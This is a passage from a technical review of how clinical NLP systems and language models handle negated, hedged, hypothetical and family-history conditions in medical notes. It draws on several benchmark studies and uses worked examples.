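The model therefore suppresses "Madrid" and promotes a stock replacement, without using stored information about the right answer to determine what to exclude. The suppression can be too weak. One attention head normally gives over a third of its attention to words like "Spain", which point to the answer. Under negation, that share fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. The model also fails more often when the stock replacement is itself the answer to avoid. Gemma changed its answer 34.2% of the time in those cases,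 compared with 53.2% when the stock replacement was a different answer.

The researchers' remedy is a form of training that exaggerates the shift the model already makes. For each pair they compute target logits:

> target = original + β × (negated − original)

With β at 1, the target is the model's response to the negated question. The method raises β until another answer leads the original one by a set fraction of the original answer's former lead. Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the original question, a lead of 6, and that negation changes the scores to 7 and 6, so Madrid still leads. If Paris must lead by half the original margin, or 3 points, β has to be 1.8, which makes the targets 4.6 for Madrid and 7.6 for Paris. The model is then trained to reproduce these targets. The correction is larger when the original answer was more confident, which is where the untrained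 model fell short.

After this training on one of the six datasets, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 96.6% of held-out cases from that dataset, up from 58.1%. On the other five datasets the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Conventional fine-tuning on sample answers raised the rates about as much, but the model then kept repeating the same few answers. The new method helped less when the favourite answer was the one to avoid, with those cases improving only from 34.2% to 40.2% in a separate breakdown.

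In both studies' accounts, a strong association can persist despite a "not", but the explanations differ. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to late attention heads that counteract the negation, while Yoon and colleagues find that the correction is too weak. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so both could be right.

Both studies used general-knowledge prompts, so applying their findings to clinical notes is an inference. Their models had to supply a word that was not in the text, whereas a model that labels "denies chest pain" is given both the symptom and the negation cue. If the same mechanism operates on notes, the risk should be greatest when the rest of the note points to the negated condition. For example, a summary of a note that says "no chest pain" would be more likely to wrongly include chest pain if the note described a sweating smoker with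 arm pain and a blocked coronary artery than if it described a sprained ankle. Neither study tests this, but putting the same denial into different notes would be an easy way to do so.

### One "denies" over a long list

Clinical notes negate conditions in several ways, and some are much harder to read than others. (The examples below are invented unless a source is named.) A review of systems, the part of a note that runs through possible symptoms, often hangs a whole list on one verb:

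> Denies fever, chills, night sweats, weight loss, chest pain, palpitations, cough, wheeze, nausea, vomiting, rash.

A single word can negate a list of eleven symptoms that begins "fever, chills, night sweats, weight loss". The original NegEx applies the negation to only the next five words, so it would stop in the middle of "weight loss" and leave the remaining symptoms with the default label, "present". Lists also caused some of the errors made by van Aken and colleagues' best BERT model, even though it has no fixed reach. These errors tend to come in groups, since a system that fails to apply the negation to the rest of a list can label half a dozen absent symptoms as present.

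A qualifier at the end of a list can narrow the denial. "Denies cough, wheeze, shortness of breath at rest" does not rule out shortness of breath on the stairs, and a doctor may have added "at rest" because the patient does get breathless there. A system that labels "shortness of breath" absent has followed the negation cue correctly but lost the useful detail that the denial applies only at rest.

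"Denies" also reports what the patient said, which may differ from what the doctor found. A note can correctly read "Denies fever. Temp 39.1". The word "fever" is labeled "absent", although the patient has a fever. A program that labels each mention separately won't detect the conflict, so a later processing step or a person has to compare the label with the temperature.

### Negation after a list

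A negation at the end creates a different problem, because the reader has to work out how far back it applies. This is common in Japanese, where the predicate normally comes last. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, had language models extract symptoms, vaccinations and dates from notes written at five primary care clinics in Japan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that received 18 worked examples, had a macro F1 of 0.875 over nine categories of information. Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned on 500 notes, reached 0.906, but the difference was too small to show that either was better. Hand-written rules scored 0.685.

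Many of the language models' errors involved several findings followed by one collective negation. For example, "Diarrhea, nausea negative" (in translation) could mean that the patient has neither symptom, or has diarrhoea without nausea. In "Abdominal pain and vomiting. Wheezing negative", the full stop suggests that the first two symptoms are present, but a hurried doctor might have meant to rule out all three.

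Yoshihara and colleagues don't count these errors, but say that human experts would also find it hard to agree on such sentences. This matters for the scores because a single physician labelled 106 of the 151 test notes, so the reference label for an ambiguous list may be just one of two reasonable readings. A better model can't remove that ambiguity, but the doctor writing the note could by adding "both negative".

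### Contrast after "but"

Rules usually cope with "but", which ends the scope of a denial. They even get "No complaints but a mild headache" right, where "but" means "except" and the headache is present. The trouble starts when the writer leaves the word out:

> Denies fever, chills, has productive cough.

The verb "has" is the only sign of the contrast here. A program that doesn't treat it as the end of the negation's scope will mark the cough as absent, even though the cough may be the reason for the visit.

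A second negative after "but" causes another kind of error. "Denies chest pain but not palpitations" means the patient does not deny palpitations and so probably has them. A rule-based program that applied each of its rules correctly would still end the scope of "denies" at "but", find "not" directly before "palpitations", and label them absent.

### Double negatives

The phrases below show why a program can't handle such sentences by counting the negatives and treating an even number as "present".

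| Phrase | Negatives | Status of the pain |
|---|---|---|
| "never without pain" | 2 | present |
| "no longer pain-free" | 2 | present |
| "no relief of pain" | 1 | present |
| "denies no pain" | 2 | literally present, but the writer probably meant absent |

In "no relief of pain", the negation applies to the relief, not the pain. The earlier example of a patient who denies that her chest pain has resolved works the same way, since "resolved" reverses the meaning even though it isn't a word like "no" or "not". To interpret these phrases correctly, a system has to identify what each negative applies to.

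"Denies no pain" is harder still. In everyday English people often use two negatives to mean one, and a doctor who dictates quickly might do the same. A careful reader would look for other evidence, such as a pain score or a prescription for painkillers, but a system given only one sentence can't.

### Negation inside a word

"Afebrile" contains its own negation. A program that looks for the word "fever" finds nothing to label in "Afebrile overnight". If it instead treats "afebrile" as the mention, it can correctly label it "present", because the patient is afebrile. Both "fever: absent" and "afebrile: present" are accurate, but a later search for patients without fever will find only the first unless the software links the two terms.

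A dictionary is enough for a small set of such words. It can translate "afebrile" to no fever, "anicteric" to no jaundice and "nontender" to no tenderness. A general rule that treats such prefixes as negation would do harm, because "aphasia" (loss of language), "apnoea" (a pause in breathing) and "anuria" (failure to produce urine) also begin with a prefix that means "without", yet they name serious conditions, which a phrase such as "no apnoea" reports as absent.

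Words with built-in negation, such as "afebrile", can themselves be negated, as in "no longer afebrile", which means that the fever is back. Zhou and colleagues describe attention heads that carry a separate "not" to the word it negates. This mechanism may not apply to "afebrile", because they tested only negation cues that are separate words and left words such as "unhappy" for later work. A model has probably seen "afebrile" often enough to know it as a unit, but that is less certain for rare or misspelled words.

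### A comparison on German emergency notes

Languages express negation differently, and there are fewer medical texts to train on in German than in English. Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, compared three models on patient histories from the emergency department of Klinikum Stuttgart. They wanted to list the symptoms each patient actually had, so the models had to tag negation words as well as symptoms and body parts. The program could then drop the negated symptoms.

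| Model | Precision on negation | Recall on negation | F1 on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioGottBERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| GLiNER, no fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Nemo, prompted | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

BioGottBERT is a BERT model trained on German biomedical text, and GLiNER is a general-purpose model for finding terms. Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 chat model with 12 billion parameters, missed 84% of negation expressions. Each miss could cause the Stuttgart program to treat "no dyspnea" as a symptom the patient has.

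The table makes the size of the gap look more certain than it is. The test set held about 22 texts, 15% of the 150 that were labelled. Before the researchers tightened their guidelines, the two annotators agreed with each other only to an F1 of 0.72 across all the kinds of term. The task also suits an encoder better than a chat model, which may well interpret "no dyspnea" correctly and still fail to list "no" as a separate item. It would have been fairer to ask the chat model directly which symptoms the patient had.

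Diaz Ochoa and colleagues ran every model on the hospital's own servers to protect patient data, which ruled out the largest models. They expect Mistral's much larger hosted model would have done better, but their result is still relevant to hospitals under the same restriction. It also agrees with the London comparison, where a fine-tuned BERT also found more of the not-present mentions than the prompted models did.

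### Questions whose answer is "no"

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, appears to have trouble with negation in clinical guidelines. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) drew more than 10,000 questions from such guidelines, each with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". The model was right on 31.6% of the questions whose answer was "no". They link this low score to double negatives and complicated negative wording in the guidelines. In their example, the model answered "yes" when asked whether dry needling (a treatment with thin needles) adds any benefit for chronic neck pain, although the guideline said that it "provides no added benefit".

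But according to the study's description of its methods, the model received only the question, so it could not have misread the sentence. The 31.6% therefore mostly measures whether GPT-4o-mini knew or could guess what the guideline recommended.

The breakdown of the errors also doesn't look like a simple failure to notice "no". There were 1,450 questions with that answer:

| Answer from GPT-4o-mini | Questions | Share |
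|---|---|---|
| "no" (correct) | 458 | 31.6% |
| "no evidence" | 751 | 51.8% |
| "yes" | 241 | 16.6% |

Most of the model's errors were overly cautious answers, and it made the same mistake on 2,923 questions whose answer was "yes". It answered "yes" to only one in six of the questions whose answer was "no". In another part of the study, on systematic reviews, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy rose from 60.3% to 91.6% when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. The model therefore seems to do much better when it is given the relevant text, although these accuracy figures cover all answers, not just negative ones.

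"No evidence" usually means something different in patients' notes than in guidelines. A guideline that says there is no evidence for a treatment leaves open whether the treatment works. A radiologist who writes "no evidence of pneumonia" normally means that there is no pneumonia, and the i2b2/VA rules label such a finding "absent". A model that applied the guideline meaning to radiology reports would label many clearly negated findings as uncertain.

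### Negated answers about X-rays

Models that read images can make the opposite mistake and choose a negation when the condition is present. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked models which finding was present on a chest X-ray and offered the correct finding, its negation and another finding, such as "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis". On 235 such questions, accuracy was 31.49% for Google's MedGemma-4B, 30.21% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 62.55% for GPT-4o. MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each chose the negation of a visible finding 153 times, and GPT-4o did so 25 times. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, never did. When the researchers replaced the negated option with a finding that was absent, MedGemma-4B's accuracy on matched questions rose from 30.0% to 56.7%, but GPT-4o's fell from 62.4% to 45.7%. The word "No" therefore explains a large part of MedGemma-4B's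 errors, and difficulty reading the X-ray probably explains much of the rest. The multiple-choice format makes this error more likely, so these figures don't show how often the same models would wrongly write "no consolidation" in a report.

### Why plain negation usually scores well

Despite these difficulties, "absent" usually has the highest score of any label except "present". Both van Aken and colleagues' BERT and Stinard's rules did much better on it than on "possible". One exception is Mistral 7B, which missed most of the not-present conditions in the London notes.

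One reason is that most negations in notes are simple. "No" and "denies" account for a large share of them, and the cue usually comes directly before the condition or list of conditions. People also agree on what these words mean, whereas they often disagree about hedges such as "consistent with". Models therefore have many clear examples to train on.

Lists probably also raise the score for "absent". A system that correctly reads the eleven denials in the review of systems above gets eleven correct answers by following one cue, while an odd sentence such as "no relief of pain" counts only once. The score is therefore weighted toward the easiest and most repetitive sentences in the notes.

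The labelling task is also easier than the questions about Spain and flightless animals, where the strongest association leads to the wrong answer. In labelling, the strongest association usually leads to the right answer, because "denies" goes with "absent" in nearly every training example. A model can score very well by learning that connection without working out what the negation applies to. This would explain how language models can fail half of a set of simple negated questions while classifiers label more than nine in ten denied symptoms correctly. It would also mean that a classifier with a high score should fail on sentences in which a negative word stands near a condition that the patient has.

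A system with a high score can also make many errors, because negation is so common. The 2010 test notes contain about 3,600 absent mentions and 890 possible ones. A system that found 97% of the absent mentions and 79% of the possible ones would still mislabel about 110 absent mentions and 190 possible ones. If it gave those 110 mentions the default label, "present", it would record conditions that the patients do not have, according to the notes.

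## Uncertain, hypothetical and conditional conditions

Many conditions mentioned in a clinical note are neither clearly present nor clearly absent. A doctor may suspect a condition, order a test for it or warn the patient that it could develop. A clinician would respond differently to each of the invented sentences below, but software often gives several of them the same label.

| What is in doubt | Sentence | What a clinician would do |
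|---|---|---|
| Whether the condition exists | "Possible pneumonia on chest X-ray" | Look for more evidence, and perhaps start antibiotics in the meantime |
| Its cause | "Iron-deficiency anaemia, likely from a bleeding ulcer" | Treat the anaemia now and look for the ulcer |
| Everything, until a test is done | "CT to rule out pulmonary embolism" | Check the scan before recording a diagnosis |
| Whether it will ever happen | "Watch for wound infection" | Tell the patient which signs to look for, but treat nothing |
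| Nothing, but it occurs only in some circumstances | "Chest tightness when walking uphill" | Investigate now, because the symptom is real |

In the anaemia sentence, as in the earlier one about a stroke, only the cause is uncertain. A system that also applied "likely" to the anaemia would wrongly label a laboratory finding as uncertain.

The request for a scan doesn't show how likely the embolism is. A doctor may order it because a clot is the most likely explanation or because a missed clot could kill the patient. The i2b2/VA labels don't separate such requests from real suspicions. In an example from *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records*, a patient has blood tests pending for four infections, including *Yersinia* and Epstein-Barr virus, and all four are labeled "possible". A researcher looking for suspected cases of these infections would find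 this patient, even if the doctor had ordered the tests only as a broad screen.

Instructions to models can blur the labels further. Wu and colleagues' instructions describe "present" problems as those that "can be present", which could equally describe possible problems.

### How much doubt a hedge expresses

Hedges differ in strength. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, ranked the 42 most common hedges in a set of chest X-ray reports. Four language models, including GPT-4o, read pairs of sentences with the finding hidden and chose the one that expressed more certainty. TrueSkill, an algorithm for ranking players of competitive games, turned these choices into a score μ for each hedge. The researchers then converted the scores into probabilities that the finding is present:

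> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

"Most likely" scored highest, at 43.44, which gives a probability of 0.84, and "less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07, or 0.17. These two values determine the curve that converts scores to probabilities, and they rest on the estimates of only two radiologists. When six doctors compared 50 pairs of hedges, their choices matched the ranking 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

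The bottom of the ranking includes hedges that mean a condition is probably absent, so a summary that shortens "less likely pneumonia" to "pneumonia" reverses the doctor's opinion.

Pneumonia is also one of the conditions that radiologists hedge most. Of 439 mentions in these reports, 193 were firm denials, 214 were tentative and only 32 were statements that the patient had it. A program that ignored the hedges would count 246 mentions as definite cases instead of 32. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, only about 1% of mentions were tentative, so the same program would make few such errors.

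### A benchmark for lost hedges

Language models now summarise and simplify this kind of text, and Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether the models keep the hedges. Their benchmark has 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six types: the assessment, hospital course and diagnosis sections of discharge summaries, the findings and impression sections of radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. The researchers extracted 9,184 pairs of a cue and the condition it applies to, and sorted them into five levels.

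| Level | Meaning | Example cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient does not have the condition | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probable | The condition is more likely present than absent | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | The condition is one reasonable possibility | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | The information is too incomplete or mixed to decide | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
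| Non-asserted | The condition is only something to test for, monitor or rule out | "r/o", "watch for" | 706 |

A rule-based program assigned the labels. It searched each sentence for about 90 cues, took the condition before or after the cue, and matched it to a medical dictionary where it could. The researchers chose rules because they didn't want to score language models against labels from another language model. They also favoured documents that covered many levels, so the benchmark contains a wider mix of cues than ordinary notes do.

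Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then each wrote a short handoff summary of every document for the next clinician and rewrote the text in plain language for the patient. Five measures compare the output with the source. The examples below assume the source reads "Right lower lobe opacity, possible pneumonia".

| Measure | What it counts | Example of an output that counts |
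|---|---|---|
| Target retained rate | The output still mentions the condition | Any of the outputs below, but not "Right lower lobe opacity" alone |
| Uncertainty retained rate | The level is unchanged | "Possible pneumonia in the right lower lobe" |
| Certainty assertion rate | The cue is gone and the condition is a fact | "Right lower lobe pneumonia" |
| Partial certainty rate | The output is more certain but still hedged | "Probable pneumonia" |
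| Over-hedging rate | The output is less certain | "Unclear whether this is pneumonia" |

The last four measures are shares of the retained conditions, so leaving out a condition affects only the first. With a plain prompt, the models retained between 33% and 55% of the conditions. Omissions aren't necessarily faults, since a short summary has to leave things out. The models kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the retained conditions and stated 38% to 45% as definite. They made smaller shifts toward certainty in 4% to 6% and over-hedged about 1% to 2%.

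Du and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, in which they told the models to use only information from the source, to preserve its level of detail, and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements".

| Model | Task | Level kept, plain prompt | Level kept, longer prompt | Stated as definite, plain prompt | Stated as definite, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
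| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient version | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient version | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Patient version | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

The longer prompt helped every model on both tasks, though less with the patient versions. It also made the models retain more conditions. For every 100 pairs in the source, it raised the number that Gemini's summaries correctly hedged or negated from about 23 to 39, but lowered the number wrongly stated as definite only from 19 to 15.

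### Do models notice the hedges they drop?

In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one condition in each short snippet, using a prompt that defined the five levels. On 500 snippets, 100 from each level, its accuracy was 78.4%. Its F1 was 94.6 for certain absence, 83.1 for indeterminate, 76.1 for non-asserted, 72.2 for probable and 67.0 for possible. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 80% to 82%, when it received two to five snippets together. It was less reliable at ranking them by certainty, and the share of sets in exactly the right order fell from 86% with two snippets to 48% with five. Random guessing would put five snippets in the right order less than 1% of the time.

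Du and colleagues conclude that models can recognise hedges but don't prioritise them when they shorten or simplify a text. The errors support this, because the models mostly seemed to remove hedges altogether, whereas a model that confused "probable" with "possible" would still write a hedge. The longer prompt also helped, although it didn't explain what any hedge meant.

However, the two tests differ too much to settle the question. Classifying one marked condition in a snippet is much easier than tracking every hedge in documents that average 572 words. Gemini may have overlooked hedges in the long documents that it would have recognised in a snippet, and the longer prompt may have helped by drawing attention to them. The other two models didn't take the recognition test. A more informative test would have each model list the uncertain conditions in the full document before summarising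 it.

The preservation scores are also hard to interpret because about 35% of the pairs are negations, such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge to lose. If negations made up the same share of the retained pairs and Gemini kept all of them in its plain-prompt summaries, it would have kept only 16% of the real hedges and turned 59% into definite statements, which is much worse than the published averages. If it instead lost negations as often as hedges, its summaries would have presented more than a third of the conditions the notes ruled out as present. That is hard to believe, given how well Gemini classified certain absence. Du and colleagues don't break these scores down by level, so readers can't check either possibility.

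A third possibility is that the scoring misread faithful rewordings. The researchers explain how they found each condition in the output, but not how they decided its level there. If they searched for the cues on their own list, "You do not have pneumonia" would count as a statement that the patient has pneumonia, because the list includes "no" but not "do not have". The list also lacks some ordinary hedges:

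- It has "concerning for" but not "worrisome for", although *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) gives the two as interchangeable.
- It lacks "or", as in "atelectasis or pneumonia", which was the most common hedge in the X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied.

This kind of scoring would mark down plain-language versions most because they use fewer standard phrases, and they did get the lowest scores. The four outcome rates also omit 7% to 16% of the retained pairs, and the largest gap is in a patient version.

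The reference labels contain errors. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and judged 82% of them correct on average. "Possible" and "could be" are listed as cues for both the possible and non-asserted levels. The paper's main table lists "suspicious for" as a cue for probable, but in the full list it is under possible. Gemini's low F1 on "possible" may therefore be partly due to the labels.

A hedge can also disappear for a good reason. *Contextual property detection in Dutch diagnosis descriptions for uncertainty, laterality and temporality* (Klappe, van Putten and colleagues, 2021) examined 175,210 diagnosis descriptions that clinicians at five hospitals had edited. The clinicians had added uncertainty to 9.9% of them and removed it from 1.3%. A clinician who changes "suspected glaucoma" to "glaucoma" may be recording a confirmed diagnosis. Similarly, pneumonia may be possible on the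 first day of a long hospital stay and certain by the third. A summary that says "pneumonia" would then be right, but the benchmark keeps only one cue for each condition in a document, so it could count the summary as an error.

These problems affect the comparison between prompts less, because both prompts used the same documents and labels. But the longer prompt also told the models to stay close to the source, which would make their hedges easier to detect with a cue list. The longer prompt probably does help, though the benefit may be smaller than the difference in scores.

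### Other tests of rewritten reports

Changes in certainty can also be measured without a cue list. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini compare each source with its rewrite and judge which expressed more certainty. They checked its judgments against those of 129 people recruited online. The model's judgments were closer to the group's average judgment than a typical person's were, although the people often disagreed with one another.

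Five models rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Certainty changed in 24% to 38% of the paraphrases and 13% to 27% of the simplified versions for patients. Four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse. When the original sentence was uncertain, the models made it more certain in about 25% to 30% of cases. This range includes small shifts, yet it is lower than the 38% to 45% that Du and colleagues counted as fully definite.

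Part of the difference could come from the tasks, since summarising a long document requires a model to drop more words. The settings may also matter. Du and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable next word, and Belem and colleagues found that this setting increased distortion. But simplification changed certainty less often than paraphrasing in four of the five models, which is some reason to suspect that the cue-based scores penalised plain language too heavily.

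In whole X-ray reports, the rate fell to 2–5% of sentences. Most sentences in a report probably have no hedge to lose, so this figure doesn't mean models handle hedges better in longer texts. Belem and colleagues haven't validated this version of their judge against human readers.

Larger models weren't consistently better at preserving a sentence's level of certainty when paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it in 29% of sentences and Claude Opus 4.7 in 27%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4 nano, 11% for GPT-5.4 mini and 19% for the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, which makes its low figure a little suspicious, although an older scoring method ranked the three GPT models in the same order. All of these models are older than the best ones of December 2026.

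The errors can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This could matter in hospitals, where a discharge summary may draw on earlier summaries.

Belem and colleagues also tested instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty, but only on scientific text. Together, the instructions reduced the share of distorted paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The models then lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, which removed most of the overall bias but left many individual sentences wrong. Errors that cancel out across a dataset can still mislead a doctor reading about one patient.

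*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) changed words in radiology reports and checked whether the patient summaries changed too. When "no evidence" of gallbladder inflammation was replaced with "cannot exclude", the new summary correctly said that inflammation could not be ruled out. GPT-5-mini failed to reflect 22% of 382 changes to confidence terms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 20%. For changes to the names of diseases and abnormalities, the failure rates were 8% and 12%. The word "suspicious" was especially difficult, with failure rates of 52% and 59%, though these come from only 46 cases.

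Here, too, the scoring may have missed good paraphrases. GPT-5 listed the differences between the old and new summaries, and a program searched that list for the changed terms. A summary that turned "suspicious" into "worrying" might count as a failure. Two radiologists also judged whether 105 summaries had kept the right level of certainty. Their agreement was an F1 of 0.50, about what two people would reach by answering yes or no at random. This makes the study's overall certainty scores, around 0.85 for GPT-5-mini, hard to interpret.

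*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares final notes with drafts from ambient AI, software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. In the passages they replaced, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them. This is indirect evidence that the drafts were too certain, although the clinicians may also have had doubts they didn't express during the visit.

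Training a model to hedge can make it overuse the most common hedges, as happened in *UR²-MLLM* (2026) with a model that writes radiology reports from images. If every doubtful finding becomes "likely", the reader can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

### Why similarity scores miss a lost hedge

Researchers often score generated text by its similarity to a reference. The simplest scores count shared words, and they can reward exactly the wrong change. Here is the earlier source sentence with two possible rewrites:

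| Text | F1 for shared words |
|---|---|
| Source: "Right lower lobe opacity, possible pneumonia" | |
| "Right lower lobe opacity, pneumonia" | 0.91 |
| "Opacity in the right lower lobe may be pneumonia" | 0.67 |

The first rewrite drops the uncertainty but changes only one word, so it scores higher than the second, which keeps the uncertainty but words it differently.

BERTScore is more flexible because it uses BERT to pair each word with the most similar word in the other text, so "may" and "possible" can partly match. But a missing hedge is still only one word among many. In the tests by Du and colleagues, every combination of model, task and prompt had a BERTScore between 82% and 86.5%. For Gemini's summaries, the longer prompt raised the share of conditions at the right level by 17 percentage points but raised BERTScore by less than 2 points.

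In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a useful score should separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. They consider replacing a statement that pneumonia is "radiographically indeterminate" with "Pneumonia exists" a serious error, but they treat a change from "a possible infiltrate is suggested" to "an infiltrate is likely present" as insignificant. Du and colleagues would count the second change as a partial shift toward certainty. The disagreement is reasonable, since a shift from possible to likely might change one patient's treatment but not another's.

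Newer scores that use language models can still have this problem. Li and colleagues point out that several of them rely on the same six categories of error, such as a missing finding or a wrong location, and none of the six covers a change in uncertainty.

### Hypothetical and conditional statements

There is much less evidence on hypothetical conditions, which may never happen, and conditional ones, which already happen in certain circumstances.

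The word "if" can introduce either a conditional or a hypothetical condition. "He gets breathless if he climbs stairs" describes a real symptom (conditional), while "return if breathless" describes a risk (hypothetical). Stinard lists "if" as a cue for conditional, and "risk of" and "screening for" as cues for hypothetical. Under the i2b2/VA definitions, a fever in "return if fever develops" is hypothetical, so the two schemes can label the same sentence differently. This may be one reason Stinard reports only 3 hypothetical and 8 conditional mentions among roughly 3,900 (about 0.1% and 0.2%), well below the shares in the 2010 test notes.

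Kocaman and colleagues avoided the distinction by merging the two labels when they tested GPT-4o. This makes the task easier, but a clinician could not act on the merged label because it covers both a symptom that needs investigation now and one the patient may never have. The distinction was also difficult for older software. The best system in the 2010 contest had an F1 of 88 for hypothetical problems but only 26 for conditional ones.

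The tests of rewriting provide little evidence about either category. Du and colleagues group "watch for" and "monitor for" with "rule out" in the non-asserted level, so even a score for that level would mix future risks with pending tests.

Discharge instructions show why future risks need to be handled separately from current findings. A nurse may examine a surgical wound, find no redness or drainage, and tell the patient to call if either appears. The symptoms are correctly described as absent now and hypothetical for the coming week. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that give patients discharge advice, treats a symptom's recorded absence as neither supporting nor contradicting advice to watch for it. The judge decides separately whether the advice is sound, because a sensible warning may not appear in the note.

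A summary can dangerously drop the circumstances in which a conditional symptom occurs. "Short of breath when climbing stairs" could become "short of breath", which a doctor might read as breathlessness at rest and treat as an emergency. The shorter version is no more certain than the original, so a measure of lost hedges would not detect the change.

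## Conditions that belong to a relative

When a condition belongs to someone other than the patient, clinicians usually show this in one of four ways. (Examples without a named source are invented.)

| Cue | Example | Whose condition |
|---|---|---|
| Section heading | "FAMILY HISTORY", then "colon cancer" six lines below | a relative's |
| Kinship word | "Her sister has lupus" | the sister's |
| Possessive | "Worried about her father's dementia" | the father's |
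| Pedigree-style list | "Mother: DM, HTN. Father: MI at 45" | diabetes and hypertension are the mother's, the heart attack is the father's |

In a pedigree-style list, each relative's name applies to everything up to the next name. Some doctors use commas to separate both conditions and relatives, as in "Mother DM, HTN, father MI at 45", and a program that misplaces the boundary between relatives by one item assigns the mother's hypertension to the father.

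A condition mentioned near a kinship word may belong to the relative or to the patient. In "Lives with her mother and has asthma", the asthma is the patient's. *Improving Extraction of Clinical Event Contextual Properties from Electronic Health Records* (2024) gives the example of a GP recommending a colonoscopy "due to family history". A relative had the disease, but the patient will have the procedure. In another of its examples, a physician "diagnosed her with Hodgkin Lymphoma", and the correct label is "patient". If the previous sentence were about the patient's sister, "her" would refer to the sister.

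### Parents, newborns, donors and partners

In a child's record, the parent is often the person speaking:

> Mom reports fever for two days, denies vomiting.

The fever is the child's, but a program that treats every "mom" as an experiencer cue would assign it to the mother and leave the child with no recorded symptoms. Ignoring mentions of parents in children's notes doesn't work either, because the next sentence might be "Mom has had a cough too". If the patient is a girl, "Mom reports she had asthma as a baby" could describe the girl or her mother.

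A newborn's record often includes the mother's conditions, such as "Maternal fever during labour". This fever matters to the baby because the mother may have passed on an infection, but it has nothing to do with inherited risk. The word "maternal" is ambiguous. In "maternal diabetes" it means that the mother has the illness, while in "maternal grandmother" it only identifies the side of the family. In the mother's own record, the same sentence about the fever should be labelled "patient".

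Notes also record conditions that belong to donors and partners. "Donor hepatitis C positive" and "Partner treated for chlamydia" describe infections the patient could catch but not inherit. With a single label for "someone else", a search for inherited risk would return the partner's chlamydia along with a mother's breast cancer. Separate labels for "family" and "other" solve most of this, but a brother who donates a kidney to the patient fits both. The brother's hepatitis matters because the transplant could transmit it, while his later heart attack matters because it may point to an inherited risk.

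### Negated, uncertain and past illnesses in relatives

"No family history of breast cancer" rules out the disease only in the patient's relatives. The patient may well have breast cancer herself, which could be why the doctor asked. A program that links "no" to "breast cancer" and ignores the words between them would mark her cancer as absent. "Adopted, family history unknown" isn't a denial, because the relatives' medical history is unknown.

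A relative's illness can also be uncertain, like the father's possible stroke in an earlier example, or past. The label "past" matters less for a relative than for a patient. A mother's breast cancer at 44 adds to her daughter's risk even if doctors cured it decades ago, and the mother's age at diagnosis matters much more than whether the cancer is past. *Family History Extraction From Synthetic Clinical Narratives Using Natural Language Processing* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. For a patient with this disease, a sudden cardiac death before 40 in a parent, sibling or child is a significant risk factor. Neither an uncle's death at 38 nor a father's at 60 would meet that criterion.

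### How splitting a note removes the heading

A patient's record is often too long to give to a language model in full. Many systems therefore cut the notes into passages and use retrieval, which means that they search for the passages most relevant to a question and give the model only those. Suppose a note contains these lines:

> FAMILY HISTORY
> Mother, 71:
> - type 2 diabetes
> - breast cancer at 44
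> - hypertension
>
> SOCIAL HISTORY
> Never smoked.

The cue can disappear in four steps:

1. The program cuts the note into passages of a fixed length, and one cut happens to fall after "type 2 diabetes".
2. The heading and the word "Mother" stay in the first passage. The second begins with "breast cancer at 44" and runs on into the social history.
3. A doctor asks whether the patient has ever had breast cancer. The search picks the second passage, because it is the only one that mentions the disease.
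4. The model receives a passage with no sign of another person. It follows the usual convention that an unmarked condition is the patient's, and answers that she had breast cancer at 44.

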